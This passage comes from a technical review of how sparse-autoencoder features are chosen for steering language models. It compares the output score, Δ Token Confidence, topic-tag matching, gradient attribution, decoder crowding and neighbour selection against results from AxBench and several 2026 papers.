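Every AxBench concept comes with a single feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The filter doesn't substitute a better feature. The filtered SAE averages therefore cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the averages for ReFT-r1, LoRA and the other methods cover all 500 concepts at each layer.

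Arad and colleagues do not report how many passed, but the averages set a limit. At layer 20, the unfiltered scores add up to 500 × 0.293, or 146.5. No concept can score below zero, so the scores of the remaining concepts can't add up to more than this. With an average of 0.546, that allows at most

$$\frac{146.5}{0.546} \approx 268$$

concepts. The filter must therefore have removed at least 232 of the 500, or 46%. The same calculation for layer 31 gives at least 89, or 18%.

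These minimums assume that every removed concept scored zero, which is unlikely. If the removed concepts at layer 20 averaged 0.2, only about 134 would remain.

The remaining concepts may also be easier for any method. The output score favours features that promote a single word, which is easy to add to an answer and easy for a judge to spot. If so, ReFT-r1 and LoRA would also score higher on those concepts. A fair comparison would use their averages on the same subset.

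SAEs can improve on the original AxBench result without dropping concepts. SAELogits' *Results*, a project page for another SAE steering method, reports a score of 0.351 on all 500 concepts at layer 31, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This is two and a half times the 0.140 that Wu and colleagues found, but still below ReFT-r1's 0.401.

How much the missing concepts matter depends on the use. The filter is enough for someone who can choose among many concepts, for instance to find a few striking demonstrations. Someone who needs a particular concept, and finds that the filter rejects its feature, learns only that the labelled feature is a poor choice. They could score other features for the same concept and use the best, but AxBench offered only one candidate per concept, so this test didn't measure how often a better one exists.

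## How has the output score fared in later tests and against other selection methods?

Two later papers tested the output score directly. Wang and colleagues used it to choose features for three models, and steering scores on AxBench rose by 70% to 80%. Jørgensen and Hansen used it as one step in a longer selection method and found it made only a modest difference. The two results are compatible because Jørgensen and Hansen had already matched features to topics that people had labelled, and those features steered fairly well without the score.

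### A test on new dictionaries and a new model

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba). Each SAE had about 16,000 features and took its input from one middle layer. They sampled 100 features per SAE, used automatically generated descriptions of those features as the concepts, and scored the steering using AxBench's procedure with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

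| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by Δ Token Confidence, their own measure | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The middle row is good independent evidence for the output score. Arad and colleagues had found that filtering improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues got a factor of 1.8 at the same layer with different SAEs and a different judge. The Qwen result shows that the gain isn't limited to Gemma models. But the steering scores are still low. The 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B is less than half of LoRA's score at layer 20 in AxBench.

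### Matching features to topics

Jørgensen and Hansen wanted better feature labels than Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions. They ran posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", through Gemma-2-9B. They then tested every SAE feature as a possible detector for every tag. A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They tried shares from 5% to 95% and kept the best one for each pair of feature and tag.

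They scored each pair with a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that combines how many tagged posts a detector finds with how few false alarms it raises:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature detects, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it wrongly detects. In ordinary F1, $w$ is 1, which makes scores for common and rare tags hard to compare. The calibrated version treats every tag as if it appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$, instead of its true share, $\pi$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, $w$ is then about 10, so a wrong detection counts ten times as much as a miss. If a feature for such a tag detects 60 of 100 tagged posts and wrongly detects 10 untagged ones, its ordinary F1 is 0.71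 and its calibrated F1 is 0.46.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. For each pair, they chose the steering strength by cross-validation on 20 instructions, whereas AxBench used five.

On several forums, steering with the chosen features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better. When a model steered with a feature matching the tag "alcohol" was asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5 out of 2.

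Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got results close to AxBench's, so their test was probably not much easier in general. The comparison with LoRA is less direct because they took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on other concepts, and short tags are probably easier to work into an answer. Prompting also scored higher with the tags.

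Removing the output score from the pipeline reduced performance only modestly. Even without the score, the pipeline's features steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Clearer labels therefore can't explain the whole gain, because the pipeline had also used the activation evidence to find features that steer well.

This counts somewhat against the view that steering fails because people choose features by what activates them. It also seems to conflict with AxBench, where features that were better at detecting the concepts were slightly worse at steering. One difference is that AxBench needed a feature for each of its 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore the remaining tags.

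The kind of feature probably matters too. A feature that is active on more than 5% of a post's tokens is likely to follow a topic rather than a single word. The "contact" feature, which made the model write "lenses", might not reach 5% even in a post about contact lenses. A feature that recognises a topic usually also makes the model write about it, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The tag matching may therefore have removed most of the features like "contact" and "primary", leaving few for the output score to filter out.

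Activation evidence is much less useful for choosing steering features when it only shows that a feature is easy to describe. Wang and colleagues measured a feature's interpretability by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict which of 14 new excerpts would activate it. They compared each SAE's average interpretability with its average steering score using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features, steering scores fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. One feature that perfectly detected the symbol pi had a steering score of zero.

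### Measuring confidence instead of listed words

Wang and colleagues designed Δ Token Confidence to find features that change the model's predictions, whichever words they promote. For a next-token distribution $p$, let $p_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th highest probability. Then

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

They used $k = 1$, so only the most likely token in each run matters. Despite its name, $C$ falls when the model becomes more confident. For example, $\Delta C$ is −1.39 if amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if the top probability drops from 0.2 to 0.05. They looked for large changes in either direction. The set-up otherwise resembles the output score's, with a steering factor of 10 and the prompt "From my experience,".

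Unlike the output score, Δ Token Confidence has no fixed list of tokens, so it could detect the "primary" feature's effect of making "school" more likely, or the effect of a feature with no characteristic word. But it doesn't show what a feature promotes, and a feature that only disrupts the model could also get a large value. It can also miss clear effects. For example, if the most likely token is "I" with a probability of 0.4, and steering replaces it with "hair" at 0.4, $\Delta C_1$ is zero, while the output score for a "hair" feature would be about 0.4.

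Wang and colleagues report that their measure improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score. This figure is actually the average difference between two gains, both relative to using all features. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, their measure raised the score by 146.28% and the output score raised it by 74.87%, a difference of 71.41 percentage points. Averaging over the three models gives

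$$\frac{71.41 + 62.46 + 23.70}{3} = 52.52$$

Comparing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41% on Gemma-2-2B, 37% on Qwen and 13% on Gemma-2-9B. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but across all 90 SAEs, Δ Token Confidence scored 0.079 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.131).

Even these smaller gains may be overstated because of how Wang and colleagues chose the features. For each SAE, they formed several subsets, from the single most extreme feature to the top 20% in each direction, then tested them all on AxBench and kept the best. Some subsets this small will do well by luck, so the search would raise the score even if the ranking were useless. They used subsets of the same size for the output score, but that doesn't ensure they tried as many subsets for it. Running the same search on random subsets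 would show how much of the gain comes from the search.

They also chose $k = 1$ because it steered best in their tests. With other values, their measure still beat the output score, but sometimes only narrowly. On Qwen, for example, their measure got 0.302 with $k = 5$, against 0.292 for the output score.

Some of the concepts were also so vague that a high steering score for them is weak evidence of control. One of the paper's examples of a strong steering feature has the description "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which fits almost any sentence. Steered with this feature, the model wrote about The Body Shop planning to open a branch, and the feature's steering score was 1.32.

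### Estimating an effect from gradients

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which activation evidence is not enough to predict what steering will do. Two coordinates of the model's state are always equal in natural text, but the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone has no effect on the output.

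Their general proof uses the same idea. Let $F(x)$ be the output we care about when the state is $x$, and let $x_1$ be one of the observed states. Now define a second function

$$F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

where $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between observed states. The extra term is zero for all the observed data, so any statistic computed from the data is the same for $F$ and $F'$. But if we steer by adding $\Delta$ to the state, the effects on the two functions differ by $\zeta^{\top}\Delta$. Unless $\Delta$ is a combination of the observed differences, this can be any number. The data therefore can't tell us how large the effect of steering is, or even whether it is positive.

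In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit pointed outside the observed differences between prompts. However, they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and the differences between 11 prompts can cover at most ten of the state's thousands of dimensions. A larger sample would probably cover more. The proof also allows for functions that real models may never resemble, so activation evidence can still be a good guide in practice, as it was for Jørgensen and Hansen.

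Anyone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient, $\nabla F$, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the state changes. For a small edit,

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta^{\top}\nabla F(x)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for a prompt. Multiplying this gradient by each decoder direction estimates the effect of every feature in the dictionary, without a separate run for each. But the user has to choose which output to measure. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct answer in tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and adding numbers.

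Guo and colleagues tested the estimates on GPT-2, both Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B by setting one feature at a time to zero. In cases where the probability of the answer changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 91–97% of the time. Linear probes, which predict the output from activations, did so 17–35% of the time. The probes did worse than chance mainly because they used only the last token. If the feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predicted direction still differed from the gradient's in 16–54% of cases.

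Gradients become less reliable as steering gets stronger. Guo and colleagues tested whether the gradient picked the feature with the largest steering response per unit of strength in 28 combinations of model and task. It did in all 28 with small steps, in 16 when they steered by the feature's maximum activation, and in only five when they steered by five times that amount. Random guessing would be right in about three. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used even stronger steering.

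Guo and colleagues cite the output score but don't test it. Their proof isn't evidence against it, because the output score comes from an intervention rather than from activation statistics. The score also measures the effect of strong steering directly, whereas the gradient estimate becomes unreliable when steering is strong.

### How much strength a feature needs

A feature can pass a test of its effect and still need very strong steering to change the model's behaviour. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Look Before You Steer*, using features related to refusing harmful requests. For each model and layer, they took the 300 features whose activity rose most on safety-related prompts compared with neutral text. They then amplified each feature, summed the absolute changes in next-token probabilities, and dropped features with a total below 0.01.

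They describe this filter as similar to the output score, except that the filter has no list of tokens. A feature passes if it moves half a percentage point of probability from any tokens to any others. All 300 candidates passed on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 113 on Qwen3-8B and 75 to 100 on the Gemma-2 models. A fixed threshold can evidently be strict for one model and useless for another, and that may well be true of output score thresholds too.

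The output score passed every feature on Llama, which may have been correct. When Khan and colleagues steered with these features on 100 prompts, all 300 could raise the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer the same model well with their topic features, but they used different SAEs. Their test also required a fluent, relevant answer, while Khan and colleagues only removed badly broken text before counting refusals.

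Khan and colleagues then tested whether the SAE's weights could predict the lowest strength that gave this ten-point rise. They measured a feature's crowding as the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. More crowded features generally needed less strength. The rank correlation reached −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but was only about −0.2 on Llama. On Qwen3-8B it was near zero among features that reached the target. Even on Gemma, crowding helped to rank features by the strength they needed but barely helped to predict the strength itself.

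Crowded features are probably easier to steer with because adding one direction also pushes the state along similar directions. On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Crowded features may therefore be easier to steer with because they are less specific. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so it isn't clear whether lower strength makes steering with these features any safer.

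### Steering with several features at once

The output score measures the effect of amplifying one feature at a time, but many steering methods combine a hundred or more. SAEs often split a concept among several similar features, and each might have too little effect alone to pass the filter, even if they steer well together.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) worked on such combinations in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They started with four existing methods that rank features by how their activations differ between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. They took fewer features from the top of each ranking and filled the remaining places with features whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top features, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

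The tests covered three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling which of two conflicting facts the model relies on. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, success rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. Fluency hardly changed.

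The gains seem to depend on choosing suitable neighbours. On one task, adding neighbours worked better than adding random features from further down the ranking or using ten times as many features. Yet some neighbours look irrelevant. The neighbours added for a feature about differing views in relationships included one about programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44.

All four starting methods use activations, so these results don't show whether neighbours would also help features chosen by output score. A direct test would be to amplify a group of similar features together and compute one output score for the group.

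### What each method needs and predicts

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching features to tags | Labelled texts and the feature's activations on them | Which topic a feature recognises |
| Output score | One steered forward pass per feature, plus a shared unsteered pass | Whether strong steering makes a listed token likely |
| Δ Token Confidence | The same passes, but no token list | Whether strong steering changes the model's confidence |
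| Gradient attribution | A target output and one backward pass per prompt | How a small edit changes that output |
| Crowding of decoder directions | The SAE's weights only | Which features need less strength, in some models |
| Adding neighbours | Examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, activations and weights | Which features might work well together |

Only some of these methods start from what the user wants: tag matching from a topic, gradient attribution from a target output, and neighbour selection from examples of a behaviour. The output score and Δ Token Confidence rank features by how strongly they affect the model, so a user who wants a particular concept still needs another way to find candidate features for it.

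Gradient attribution could shortlist features using little compute. One backward pass per prompt estimates how all the features affect a chosen word, while the output score requires a steered pass for each feature. The output score could then be computed for only the most promising features, to check whether their effects survive strong steering. This combination is untested in these papers, and it would miss any feature that has little effect in small amounts but works well when amplified.
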